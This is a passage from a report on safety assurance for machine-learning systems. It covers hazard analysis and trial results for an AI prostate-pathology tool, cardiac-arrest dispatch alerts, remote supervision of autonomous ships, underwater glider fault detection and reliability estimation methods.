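NHS England is now revising both standards. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. It accepts in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the current versions don't adequately address AI. According to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. One question was whether the guidance on applying the standards should extend to AI-enabled technology. Neither the consultation questions nor the supporting information mentions AMLAS or its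 supplement.

The revised standards could have more legal force than the current ones. NHS bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, but recent legislation allows NHS England to make future versions binding, including on IT suppliers. AMLAS will remain optional for companies such as Kheiron unless NHS England writes it into the new standards.

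## Clinical use and the people around the system

For about two years from June 2022, three English hospital trusts used an AI system called Paige Prostate to help diagnose prostate cancer. A biopsy gives the pathologist several slides of tissue to examine. For each slide, the software reports whether it found anything suspicious. If it did, it circles the most suspicious spot, shows a "tissue map" that fades out everything it classifies as benign, and estimates the cancer's grade and length. The pathologist makes the diagnosis and has to click a button to see the software's output.

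Paterson and colleagues present this project as an application of AMLAS in which new hazards appeared during deployment and prompted a review of the original hazard analysis. However, the study they cite, *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025), describes its own method and mentions AMLAS only as related work. The study is good evidence about hazards in a working hospital, but only indirect evidence about AMLAS.

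### Eight hazards in one hospital

Jia and colleagues mapped how one of the hospitals handles a biopsy, then went through the steps with the same kind of prompts York had used in its sepsis study. The team included clinicians, safety engineers and staff from Paige, the manufacturer.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
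| Software flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Right answer, but the circle is on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Right answer, but the map leaves out some of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Right answer, but the map also includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Right answer, but the map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Right answer, but the grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
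| Output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

No hazard received the top rating, "major", so the team concluded that the system needed no further safeguards.

Several of these errors occurred in real cases. On one patient's slide, the software correctly reported cancer but circled benign tissue instead of the tumour, which was 0.6 mm long. The tissue map did include the tumour, along with some benign areas.

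Jia and colleagues rated a misplaced circle as negligible because pathologists in the hospital rarely relied on the circle alone. But in an earlier study, before the software had a tissue map, one pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer, then saw the circle on benign tissue and changed the diagnosis to benign. The team accepts that it would have to raise the rating if pathologists began to search the rest of the slide less carefully.

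### Which hazards were new

Paterson and colleagues' example of a new hazard is a correct classification with an under-annotated tissue map, which leaves out some of the cancer. Jia and colleagues call this a "more refined" definition of a hazard the manufacturer had already listed, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer", although their conclusion also refers to new hazards. The three map hazards arose because the version sold in Britain and Europe has a tissue map and the version approved in the United States doesn't. The manufacturer could have analysed them before any hospital installed the product.

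A mix-up between patients is a better example of a hazard that only a hospital could find. The hospital didn't want Paige's system to have direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital's software removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. A matching mistake could give one patient another's result. The hospital's IT specialists built a safeguard that creates a unique link for each patient. The other two hospitals connected Paige's system in different ways, so their risks would differ.

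### From the tissue map back to stage 1

Even refining a hazard can change an AMLAS safety case. Suppose the software was originally required to flag slides that contain cancer. It would meet this requirement by flagging such a slide, even if its map of the slide was incomplete. But the software calculates tumour length from the map, and doctors consider the amount of tumour when deciding whether a patient can safely be monitored instead of treated.

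The team would therefore have to return to stage 1 and add a requirement that the map show all the cancer. In stage 2 it would turn this into a measurable limit, such as the smallest share of the tumour's area that the map must show. In stage 3 the team would probably lack the data to test that limit, because Paige trained its detector only on whole-slide diagnoses. Pathologists would have to outline tumours by hand on a set of verification slides. Adding one feature to the screen could mean new work in most of the AMLAS stages.

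The published safety case has a branch for each group of hazards, but every branch ends in a "to be developed" symbol because the evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospitals' own safety teams.

### Results from the three hospitals

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives results from all three trusts. Pathologists used the software in 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases. In one phase, they recorded a diagnosis before seeing the software's output and then reconsidered any important disagreement. They changed 21 of 386 reports (5.4%) as a result, mostly by altering the cancer's grade. Local specialists judged that five of these changes (1.3% of the reports) could have affected the patient's care.

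Jia and colleagues had no operational data, so they based their likelihood ratings on judgement. They rated disagreement about grade as "medium" likelihood, defined as "can happen but not frequently". In these later results, the software and the pathologist gave different grades in more than a third of cancer cases at one hospital and about half at another. That sounds more like "high" likelihood. In the team's risk table, high likelihood and moderate severity make a major risk, which the team would have to reduce.

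The rating for flagging benign slides is also doubtful. In the same phase, the software flagged at least one slide in 22 of 65 cases with a benign diagnosis. Each case has about eight slides, so the rate per slide is much lower, and the scale doesn't specify which rate to use. If the likelihood were rated "medium" instead of "low", this too would be a major risk.

Neither change would prove the system dangerous. Pathologists often disagree with each other about grades, and the software and the pathologist differed by more than one grade group in only 7% of cancer cases at one hospital and 13% at the other.

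The risk table also combines the frequency of an error with the harm that follows if the pathologist accepts it. A better estimate would separate the two steps:

P(wrong diagnosis caused by the software) = P(software error) × P(pathologist accepts it | software error)

Jia and colleagues rated only the first factor, and they acknowledge that they didn't evaluate how well pathologists and software work together.

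### How the software changed pathologists' work

Immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that helps pathologists tell cancer from benign tissue, is one of the safeguards against both missed cancers and false alarms. When pathologists could consult the software at any time, the share of cases in which they requested this test fell at all three hospitals, from 39% to 24%, from 26% to 14% and from 40% to 21%. Browning and colleagues count this as a saving, and it probably is one if the software resolved real doubts. But it also means that the software led pathologists to make less use of a safeguard against the software's own errors.

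In one case, a pathologist saw a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering the stain, but waited because the software would check the slide anyway. The software flagged the area, which turned out to be low-grade cancer. If the software had missed it, the patient might have received a benign diagnosis.

Pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. Yet when they diagnosed cases before looking at the output, 11 of the 54 cases that the software had cleared were not benign. Two were cancer, and nine had small areas that were suspicious but inconclusive, a category the software wasn't trained to recognise. When pathologists could look at the output from the start, 6 of the 120 cleared cases were not benign.

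The software hadn't changed. The cases may have been easier, or pathologists may have looked harder in the earlier phase, as Browning and colleagues suggest. Pathologists may also have accepted more of the software's wrong answers, which would then have counted as correct because the study judged the software against the final diagnosis. The share of benign diagnoses didn't rise (23% before the software and 21% with it), so there is no sign of widespread missed cancers, though a handful wouldn't show up in that comparison.

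### Alerts for ambulance dispatchers

A trial in Copenhagen gives more direct evidence on whether a good model improves people's decisions. When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that listens to calls and warns the dispatcher of a suspected cardiac arrest.

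Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded 4,588, mostly because no cardiac arrest had occurred, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

| Result | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
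| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the software's advice had no clear effect on dispatchers. The software itself detected more arrests than they did, at 85% compared with 77.5% across all the calls it processed.

Alerts may still help dispatchers, since the uncertainty in the first row runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 points, which was impossible once dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of arrests. That figure was so high because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and these were probably easier for dispatchers to recognise too.

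False alarms may explain why dispatchers didn't act on more of the alerts. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to show an alert, 2,122 (82%) were not cardiac arrests. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions, so a dispatcher had little basis for telling a true alert from a false one. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests but led to 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

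### ASSIST in Wales

The Copenhagen work led to ASSIST, one of the York programme's demonstrator projects. According to the University of York, a conference presentation from Copenhagen inspired Nigel Rees of the Welsh Ambulance Service, who developed the project with Mark Sujan, a human factors specialist. They planned to adapt the software, made by the Danish company Corti, for Wales.

In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli (2022) point out that the Copenhagen trial measured outcomes without investigating why dispatchers' performance didn't improve. They planned to interview 15 to 20 ambulance staff about topics such as training, working practices and how to investigate incidents that involve AI. They also planned a clinical safety case that would start with requirements for the whole service and refine these into requirements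 for the model and its screen display. Paterson and colleagues don't list ASSIST as a use of AMLAS, but this progression from service to model requirements resembles the first two AMLAS stages.

Language was a practical problem because Corti had trained the system on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. Callers in Wales may also speak Welsh, but few cardiac arrest calls are in Welsh, so there might not be enough examples to train or test the software. Sujan and colleagues wanted the developers to provide specific evidence in the safety case that the system could handle these calls.

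The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team finished the interviews, used them to set requirements for the clinical system, and began the safety case. It describes adapting and testing the technology as later steps, so it is evidence about how to derive requirements from the people who do the work, but not about whether the alerts help Welsh dispatchers.

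### The human-factors review of 22 projects

Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*. They looked for places where each project had studied people and their work, then judged where doing so would have helped. They concluded that only ASSIST used a method for understanding the wider work system, which includes staff, tasks, equipment, the organisation and the surroundings.

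Consulting users and other interested groups was more common. In the review's examples, medical AI manufacturers commented on AMLAS, and carers and potential users answered surveys about a home-assistance robot. But Preston and colleagues argue that consultation alone doesn't make a project "human-centred". SafeSCAD called its system for predicting drivers' responses human-centred, but the reviewers disagree because the project concentrated on the driver and the algorithm. They also think the AI Clinician team could have considered the surrounding work at several AMLAS stages.

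The general point is convincing, but the count of one in 22 is less reliable. The review gives no criteria for deciding whether a project had studied the work system. Its summary describes a medication project as focused on "the clinical system rather than the technology itself", and TIGARS used methods designed to analyse interactions across a whole system. The programme's website lists 26 demonstrators, and the four missing from the review are all in healthcare. Two of them, on human factors in AI and human-centred explainability, are among the most likely to have studied people closely. Sujan and Habli also worked on ASSIST, so they were partly judging their own project. The review also can't show that more human-factors work would have made the other projects' systems safer, because it only compares descriptions of what the projects did.

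### Whether AMLAS overlooks the clinician

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) similarly criticises AMLAS itself. It rates the treatment of human–AI interaction as "minimal" because AMLAS concentrates on model properties such as robustness. A model could have all the right properties and still cause harm if a doctor trusts it too much, ignores it or misunderstands its explanation.

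They prefer STPA, which treats the doctor and the software as two controllers that exchange information and can each take unsafe actions. They found 12 unsafe actions, such as a doctor accepting a diagnosis without checking it, and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. They used these to derive six design guidelines, including showing how reliable a result is and prompting doctors to think before they agree.

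The Copenhagen trial supports the criticism. The software would have met a requirement to detect 84% of cardiac arrests, but dispatchers would have performed about the same with it as without it. However, Hagiwara and colleagues somewhat misdescribe AMLAS, attributing it to an earlier survey that York used as a starting point. Stage 1 of the actual guidance includes considering the human's role and the tendency to trust automation too much. Hagiwara and colleagues' analysis also leaves out data quality and failures of the algorithm, so it would complement AMLAS rather than replace it.

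Their proposed safeguard, still at an early stage, compares different methods of explaining the model's answer and warns the doctor when they disagree. On 40 images of skin moles and melanomas, two methods that highlight important parts of the image had an average overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat anything up to 0.4 as low agreement, so given the reported spread of scores, the great majority of images would trigger a warning. Doctors might soon ignore the warnings, as dispatchers may have ignored frequent false alarms. No clinicians took part in this test, but the researchers plan a usability study.

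York replies that AMLAS was never meant to be used alone. Paterson and colleagues regard safety as a property of the whole system and want teams to combine AMLAS with SACE or a standard for their industry. They attribute the weakness to machine-learning practice, where developers often ask whether the technology is safe instead of whether the service that uses it is safe.

That is a fair answer about the scope of AMLAS, but someone still has to write the wider safety case. The prostate project came closest to doing this, but the team left the software's effect on pathologists' judgement for later research. A hospital following York's advice would know it needs this part of the argument but would have few completed examples to copy.

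### Monitoring after deployment

Some of the missing evidence can come only from using the system. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the model against its safety requirements while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that could make those requirements out of date. A hospital can check online whether a slide is out of focus or a result is late, but it can't immediately check whether a diagnosis is right, because the pathologist's opinion is usually the only other answer to compare it with.

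Jia and colleagues recommend recording the software's output and the pathologist's diagnosis, noting the reasons for disagreements, and using regular audits to update the list of hazards. Hospitals also need to watch for changes in their own equipment and practice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* covers scanner and software updates and a misdiagnosis in children, for whom the product wasn't intended.

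Records of disagreement would miss cases in which the software and the pathologist make the same mistake. To find those, independent pathologists would have to re-examine some cases that both had called benign. If they found no missed cancers in 300 such cases, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. But at the volumes and benign rates in Browning and colleagues' study, the three hospitals would each have only about 95 to 260 such cases a year. Each would need more than a year to reach 300, even if it re-examined every case. This is a good argument for the national monitoring schemes that Jia and colleagues suggest.

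## Trials of autonomous vessels

People who supervise an autonomous ship may be hundreds of kilometres away, so they rely on a radio or satellite link to notice and correct problems. Two demonstrator projects in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme addressed this kind of supervision. BOAUT studied how operators on shore could recognise that a ship was behaving dangerously, and ALADDIN developed software that detects faults in unmanned marine vehicles. York's published examples of AMLAS in use include neither project. A separate study, partly funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has its own assurance framework and used a simulated underwater vehicle to estimate how often a learned component would fail.

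### BOAUT and the operator on shore

A remote operations centre is a shore site where people monitor an autonomous vessel and can intervene in its operation. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes the project's central question as whether such a centre can help assure that autonomous ships operate as safely as crewed ones. The team studied how operators could detect and diagnose a ship's hazardous deviations early enough to act.

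Faults are difficult to diagnose because autonomous ships are designed to leave their planned route when they detect a hazard. A ship that turns to starboard may be avoiding a fishing boat, reacting to a false radar echo or experiencing a steering fault. An alarm for every deviation would sound even when the ship was correctly avoiding a hazard, but limiting it to deviations with no explanation from the ship's software would miss cases in which the software assigned high confidence to a wrong explanation. Operators therefore need some information that doesn't come from the software they are checking, such as raw radar data or position reports from other vessels.

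The same dependence affects how much credit a safety case can give the centre:

P(uncorrected error) = P(ship makes a dangerous error) × P(shore fails to correct it | ship's error)

Suppose a ship makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 encounters and remote operators correct 90% of these errors. One encounter in 10,000 then ends in an uncorrected error. But if the radio link is down during half the errors, perhaps because one power failure has affected both the sensors and the radio, the operators can correct only 45% of all errors. The risk rises to 5.5 in 10,000, although the operators are as skilled as before.

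A safety case that relies on a remote operations centre has to support several claims, and a vessel trial can provide only part of the evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence a trial can provide | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Operators notice a dangerous deviation | Detection times for staged deviations | Attention during a long, quiet watch |
| Operators identify the cause | Share of staged faults they diagnose correctly | Faults that nobody thought to stage |
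| The link works when they need it | Measured delays and interruptions | Severe weather, remote waters and jamming |
| The ship responds in time | Measured turning and stopping distances | Other loads, speeds and sea conditions |
| The ship stays safe without help from shore | Its behaviour when testers cut the link | Busy waters where stopping is also dangerous |

The last claim overlaps with stage 7 of SACE, which covers operation outside the intended conditions. A team could use SACE to organise the argument about the ship and the centre together, and AMLAS for any learned component that detects other vessels or raises the alarm.

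### Control moves, but the master stays responsible

International rules on remote operation came after the York programme had ended. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code has applied to cargo ships since 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore.

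The same master can remain responsible for a ship while control passes between software and an operator. The software might steer in open water, an operator might take over near a port, and the software might resume afterwards. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that the people managing such a ship, on board or on shore, should be able to understand its outputs, check its decisions and override it.

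Neves da Luz points out in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that maritime rules have traditionally tied the master's authority to the ship's bridge. The MASS Code allows the master to work from a remote operations centre, but it does not determine who is responsible under international law.

DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* explains that the code treats the ship, the remote control centre, the communications link and the operators as parts of one operating system. York similarly views safety as a property of the whole system. Each proposed design still needs its own well-documented approval case, and an AMLAS case for the ship's camera software alone would not be enough for approval.

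A safety case also needs a rule for when the ship's software and its operator make conflicting decisions. Suppose the ship has begun turning to starboard to avoid another vessel when an operator, looking at a picture 25 seconds old, orders a turn to port. At 12 knots the ship has moved about 150 metres since the camera recorded that picture. If the ship always obeys the operator, a late command can undo a good manoeuvre, but if it always follows its software, the operator can't correct the errors that the centre exists to catch. One solution is for the ship to keep avoiding the hazard until the operator confirms having seen its current course, but this takes more time.

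### Five minutes to a collision

The following invented example shows how little time there may be. Two ships approach each other head-on at 12 knots each, so the gap closes at 24 knots. The autonomous ship fails to recognise the other vessel, and an independent alarm alerts the shore centre when the ships are two nautical miles apart:

time to collision = 2 / 24 hours = 5 minutes = 300 seconds

The alarm must reach the centre, the operator must notice and understand it, and the command must travel back to the ship. The ship then needs about two minutes to turn far enough.

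| Step | Good link, operator watching | Poor link, operator busy with another ship |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and images reach shore | 5 s | 25 s |
| Operator notices | 10 s | 60 s |
| Operator understands the situation | 60 s | 75 s |
| Operator chooses and enters a command | 20 s | 20 s |
| Command reaches the ship | 5 s | 25 s |
| Ship turns clear | 120 s | 120 s |
| Total | 220 s | 325 s |
| Time to spare | 80 s | −25 s |

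In the second case, the command reaches the ship while the vessels are still almost 1.2 kilometres apart. The operator's command is correct and the ship follows it, but the vessels collide because the turn takes 120 seconds and only 95 remain.

The satellite link accounts for 40 of the 105 extra seconds, and the operator accounts for the rest. A faster link would help, as would giving each operator fewer ships. The owner could also make the ship slow down whenever the link deteriorates. At 6 knots instead of 12, it would have 400 seconds before the collision, enough for every step in the second column with 75 seconds to spare. But ships steer less well at low speed, so a trial would have to measure the turn again.

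An operator's average reaction time matters less for a safety case than the slow reactions. An operator who usually needs 90 seconds but takes three minutes for one alarm in 20 would often respond in time but still be a poor safeguard.

### ALADDIN and faults in underwater gliders

ALADDIN (Assuring Long-term Autonomy through Detection and Diagnosis of Irregularities in Normal operation) dealt with slower vehicles called underwater gliders. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that movement into forward motion. *Anomaly detection and fault diagnostics for underwater gliders using deep learning* (Wu, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical speed of about 0.3 metres per second, on missions lasting several months. At that speed a glider covers about 26 kilometres a day, so its pilots have far more time to respond than the operator in the collision example.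 However, they have much less to look at, because a glider can't send live video by radio while it is underwater.

Experts currently pilot and monitor these vehicles, which is expensive and limits how many an organisation can use at once. According to the University of York's *Assuring Long-term Autonomy through Detection and Diagnosis of Irregularities in Normal operation*, the team began by defining healthy and abnormal behaviour and finding out what data past missions could provide. The team also wrote guidance on setting requirements for a vehicle's sensors.

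The project's diagnostic software, MASNet, appears in the University of York's *Verification of understanding requirements*, part of the programme's Body of Knowledge. MASNet builds on a network with three parts: an encoder that compresses sensor readings into a short code, a generator that produces artificial readings from codes, and a third part that learns to tell real combinations of readings and codes from artificial ones. If such a network learns from normal behaviour, unfamiliar readings stand out, much as unfamiliar objects did in SMIRK's autoencoder.

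Either a strong current or a fault could cause an unusual reading, so the team added a classifier that identifies the type of behaviour. Because faults are rare and data may differ between gliders, the team trained MASNet on data from both an earlier setting and the new one. An extra term in the loss function groups similar types of behaviour from the two settings together.

The team tested these methods on a real glider mission in the FRONTIERS project, with the Balearic ocean observatory SOCIB. JERICO-RI's *JS3 CALL1 REF 4020 FRONTIERS Final Project Report* (2023) says the project aimed to validate fault detection that would make gliders more reliable and help remote pilots monitor them. York reports that MASNet correctly detected the cases where a glider had lost a wing, and compares it with a simple rule based on differences in the glider's average roll angle.

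The sea data include real currents and sensor noise, so this is stronger evidence than a simulation would provide. But a lost wing is probably one of the easier faults to detect, because it unbalances the glider enough for a simple rule to be worth trying. A slowly failing pump or a sensor covered in marine growth would be a harder test. MASNet also learned from data in the new setting, so the result is stronger evidence that it can adapt to a glider than that it would work on the first day of a mission.

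A few correct detections are weak evidence about error rates. If software finds three lost wings out of three, its true miss rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). False alarms need a separate test. If 20 gliders each make six dives a day for 90 days, they make 10,800 dives in total. If the software wrongly flags 1% of those dives, pilots get 108 false alarms. If each glider has one real fault and the software finds all 20, 84% of the alarms are false, about the same share as in the Copenhagen dispatcher trial.

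MASNet is a learned component, so a company that used it to replace some of its pilots' monitoring would need an AMLAS case for it, with separate limits on missed faults and false alarms. The company would also have to decide what the glider should do after MASNet diagnoses a fault. The glider can surface and call for help, which is reasonable in open water but a poor choice in a shipping lane.

### Estimating reliability from operating conditions

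When researchers can't wait for failures to happen at sea, they can try to calculate how often failures will occur. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, proposes a method for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The method estimates the probability that a classifier will misclassify the next input it receives in use. Its central idea is that an error matters more if it happens in common conditions.

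They explain the method with a simple artificial problem in which every input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes:

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all the points in one cell should belong to the same class. The closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often an input will fall in each cell. They smoothed the pattern of the recorded points to get a probability for every cell, including empty ones. This pattern of expected use is called the operational profile.
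3. Estimate the probability of failure in each cell by giving the model random points from it and counting the wrong answers. If a cell contains recorded points from both classes, the method assumes that the model always fails there.
4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by the chance of an input falling in it, and add up the results:

P(failure) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Here wᵢ is the chance that an input falls in cell i, pᵢ is the chance that the model then fails, and m is the number of cells.

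A plain average over all cells gave a failure probability of 0.30%. Weighting by expected use raised this to 0.49%, because most errors occurred near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

On ordinary test data, the model was wrong 1.8% of the time, nearly four times the new estimate. Zhao and colleagues see the new estimate as more informative because it includes many more points around the recorded ones. But they assume that the recorded data represent real use. If the test data do too, both figures estimate the same quantity, and the gap between them needs an explanation.

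Chance may account for some of it if the test set was small. Another likely cause is how the method treats empty cells. Nobody knows the right answer in an empty cell, so the method accepts the model's most common answer there. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as always right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where a model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more data.

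The upper confidence limit that Zhao and colleagues give, 0.4899%, is also doubtful because it is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, so with the printed variance of 0.000004 the limit should be about 0.9%. The printed limit fits only if they left out the square root or if the variance column lists standard deviations. The figures for two other artificial data sets show the same discrepancy, and a later version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), repeats them.

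### A simulated inspection vehicle

Zhao and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and docks by itself. Its detector, a version of the YOLO network, had to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the cage where the vehicle docks. The team collected training images in a large simulated pool but ran the missions in a copy of a real wave tank, so the detector couldn't succeed just by memorising the training scene.

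They also explained how to connect the detector's errors to the vehicle's safety, the step missing from the stop-sign and SMIRK examples. First they looked for hazards, such as a misclassified object leading the vehicle too close to a pipeline. They then used a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the chance of a system failure from the chances of smaller failures.

For example, suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance in at most one mission in 1,000. It meets 20 objects per mission, and a backup acoustic system catches 90% of the detector's errors. If p is the highest acceptable chance of misclassifying an object, then:

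20 × p × 0.1 = 0.001, so p = 0.0005

These numbers are invented because Zhao and colleagues set no numerical target for their vehicle. They suggest basing one on the performance of human divers or remote operators, but say the necessary records may not exist.

Images cannot practically be divided into cells, because each contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two would already produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. The team instead compressed each image into eight numbers, used these to estimate how common different images were, and tested a random sample of small regions around individual images. Within a region, no pixel value differed from the original by more than 0.06. As in the AMLAS example of a mathematical proof, testing such small changes provides little evidence about large ones, like mud clouding the water.

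The simulated conditions were about equally common, so weighting made little difference to the result. The study shows that engineers can do the calculation on images, but it hardly tests whether weighting helps.

The team also removed images with more than one object and estimated only whether the detector classified an object correctly when it first appeared, leaving position, timing and tracking for later work. For the docking cage, average precision was 0.91 when a predicted box needed an intersection over union of 0.5 with the true box, but 0.34 when it needed 0.75. A vehicle might correctly identify the cage and still misjudge where to dock.

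This method is separate from AMLAS and estimates only one kind of failure. A team could include the estimate as verification evidence in AMLAS stage 5. However, AMLAS calls for balanced development data, in which rare conditions appear more often than in real use, and this method requires their real frequencies. The team could keep its balanced, labelled data for testing and estimate the weights from ordinary recordings, which don't need labels.

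### When the operating conditions are wrong

In this invented example, a detector's performance in each condition stays the same, but the vehicle moves from summer to winter work.

| Condition | Chance of misclassification | Share of images expected | Share of images in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| Cloudy water | 1% | 25% | 45% |
| Cloudy water, object half buried | 10% | 5% | 25% |
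| All conditions | – | 0.82% overall failure | 2.98% overall failure |

The same model's failure rate more than triples in winter. Testing more images in each condition would make the summer estimate more precise but no more accurate for winter. The driver-monitoring controller in SafeSCAD had the same weakness when drivers became less attentive.

Omitting a condition can make the estimated failure rate just as inaccurate. If 1% of summer images show objects covered in seaweed, and the detector fails on all of them, the true failure rate is 1.81%, not 0.82%. The original calculation leaves out these failures because it gives seaweed a weight of zero.

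Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the weights from data the vehicle collects in use and adding software that detects sudden changes in conditions. That would work fairly well for the move to winter, because the vehicle can count cloudy images without identifying what they show. For seaweed, someone would also have to label new images to discover that the detector fails on them. Until then, the vehicle could keep the greatest safe distance whenever it is uncertain, a precaution from the researchers' hazard analysis.

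### Few failures to learn from

Dangerous encounters at sea are rare, so even long trials produce little direct evidence about failures. If an autonomous ship has to avoid a collision once every 1,000 hours, its owner would need about 300 such encounters without a failure to be reasonably confident that the ship fails in fewer than 1% of them. That would take one ship 34 years of continuous sailing, and its owner would probably replace the software several times before then.

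The shore centre would gather evidence even more slowly, because it is needed only when the ship fails. If the ship fails in 1% of these encounters, a centre watching 20 ships would face a real emergency about once every seven months. Operators would have to correct 29 emergencies in a row to support a claim that they correct at least 90%, and that would take nearly 17 years.

Trials have to stage encounters and faults, as vehicle engineers do in simulators. Staged trials produce useful measurements of delays, turning times and diagnoses, but the operators expect something to happen. Results would be more realistic if testers inserted a few simulated faults into months of ordinary work without warning, though the ship would need a way to reject any dangerous command given in response.

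Owners can also share data. The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before a mandatory one takes effect, which it expects in January 2032. Reports of near misses and late interventions from several fleets would give safety engineers far more cases than any single trial. Zhao and colleagues similarly urge underwater operators to start recording how well human divers and remote pilots perform, to provide a baseline for the machines.

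## Maritime workshops and desk studies

Dangerous encounters at sea are too rare to provide much evidence, so people who work on autonomous ships also rely on expert opinion and analysis of imagined voyages. York held two workshops for the maritime industry in 2024. In 2025 Bernard Twomey, a doctoral researcher there, set out a safety process for crewless ships and the shore services that support them. This work identifies hazards and obstacles to approval but has not produced a completed AMLAS or SACE safety case for a vessel.

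### The 2024 workshops

The March workshop brought together senior people from shipbuilders, equipment suppliers, regulators, insurers, pilots, lighthouse services and consultancies, who discussed detailed examples of autonomy in use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Building a safe maritime autonomy ecosystem* (2024) names credible safety assurance, effective regulation and a convincing business case as the things that would make maritime autonomy possible. Participants were worried about the state of standards and wanted workable national and international rules sooner.

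The second workshop took place about six months later. Its attendees included ports and classification societies (which set technical rules for ships and inspect them). The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (2024) lists safety assurance, regulation, human factors and the business case as the biggest barriers. Of these, only human factors was not on the March list. The participants also saw a pressing need for a demonstrator project on maritime safety assurance, which suggests that they had no worked example to copy.

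The Centre for Assuring Autonomy twice surveyed attendees about their confidence in the development of safety assurance for autonomous systems. In the first survey, most answers ranged from "not at all confident" to "somewhat confident". In the second, most attendees chose "confident" or "very confident", though few chose the latter. The Centre suggests that the growing use of safety cases may partly explain the change.

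A change in who attended could also explain the shift in confidence. Suppose 40 people answer each survey, and 25 of them have little confidence the first time. If ten of those 25 skip the second workshop and ten confident newcomers take their places, 25 of the 40 will be confident, although nobody has changed their mind. People who accept an invitation to a second workshop on safety assurance may also be more sympathetic to the subject than the industry as a whole.

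Even a real change of opinion would be weak evidence about ships, because the question was about the development of assurance methods. For example, an insurer could believe the methods are improving quickly and still refuse to cover any existing vessel.

Approval remained slow after the second survey. In March 2025, *The transformation of maritime operations* (Molloy, 2025) described delays in getting permission even for trials. Regulators are moving towards goal-based standards, which state what a ship must achieve and leave its designers to decide how. The IMO's MASS Code takes this approach, but many people in the industry have never had to comply with such a standard. Molloy, who works at York's Centre, recommends safety cases as one way to comply.

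### A lighter process for small vessels

The second workshop also discussed "minimal assurance processes". The idea is attractive for small vessels, where full certification can cost more than the work is worth. According to the Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade body, the latest edition of the UK's Workboat Code requires full certification for small remotely operated vessels, including survey boats under 7 metres long. Its members say this has made such operations commercially unviable. They also object to needing full commercial certification before sea trials in controlled waters. These companies have a financial interest in lighter rules, but their complaint is consistent with the delays Molloy describes.

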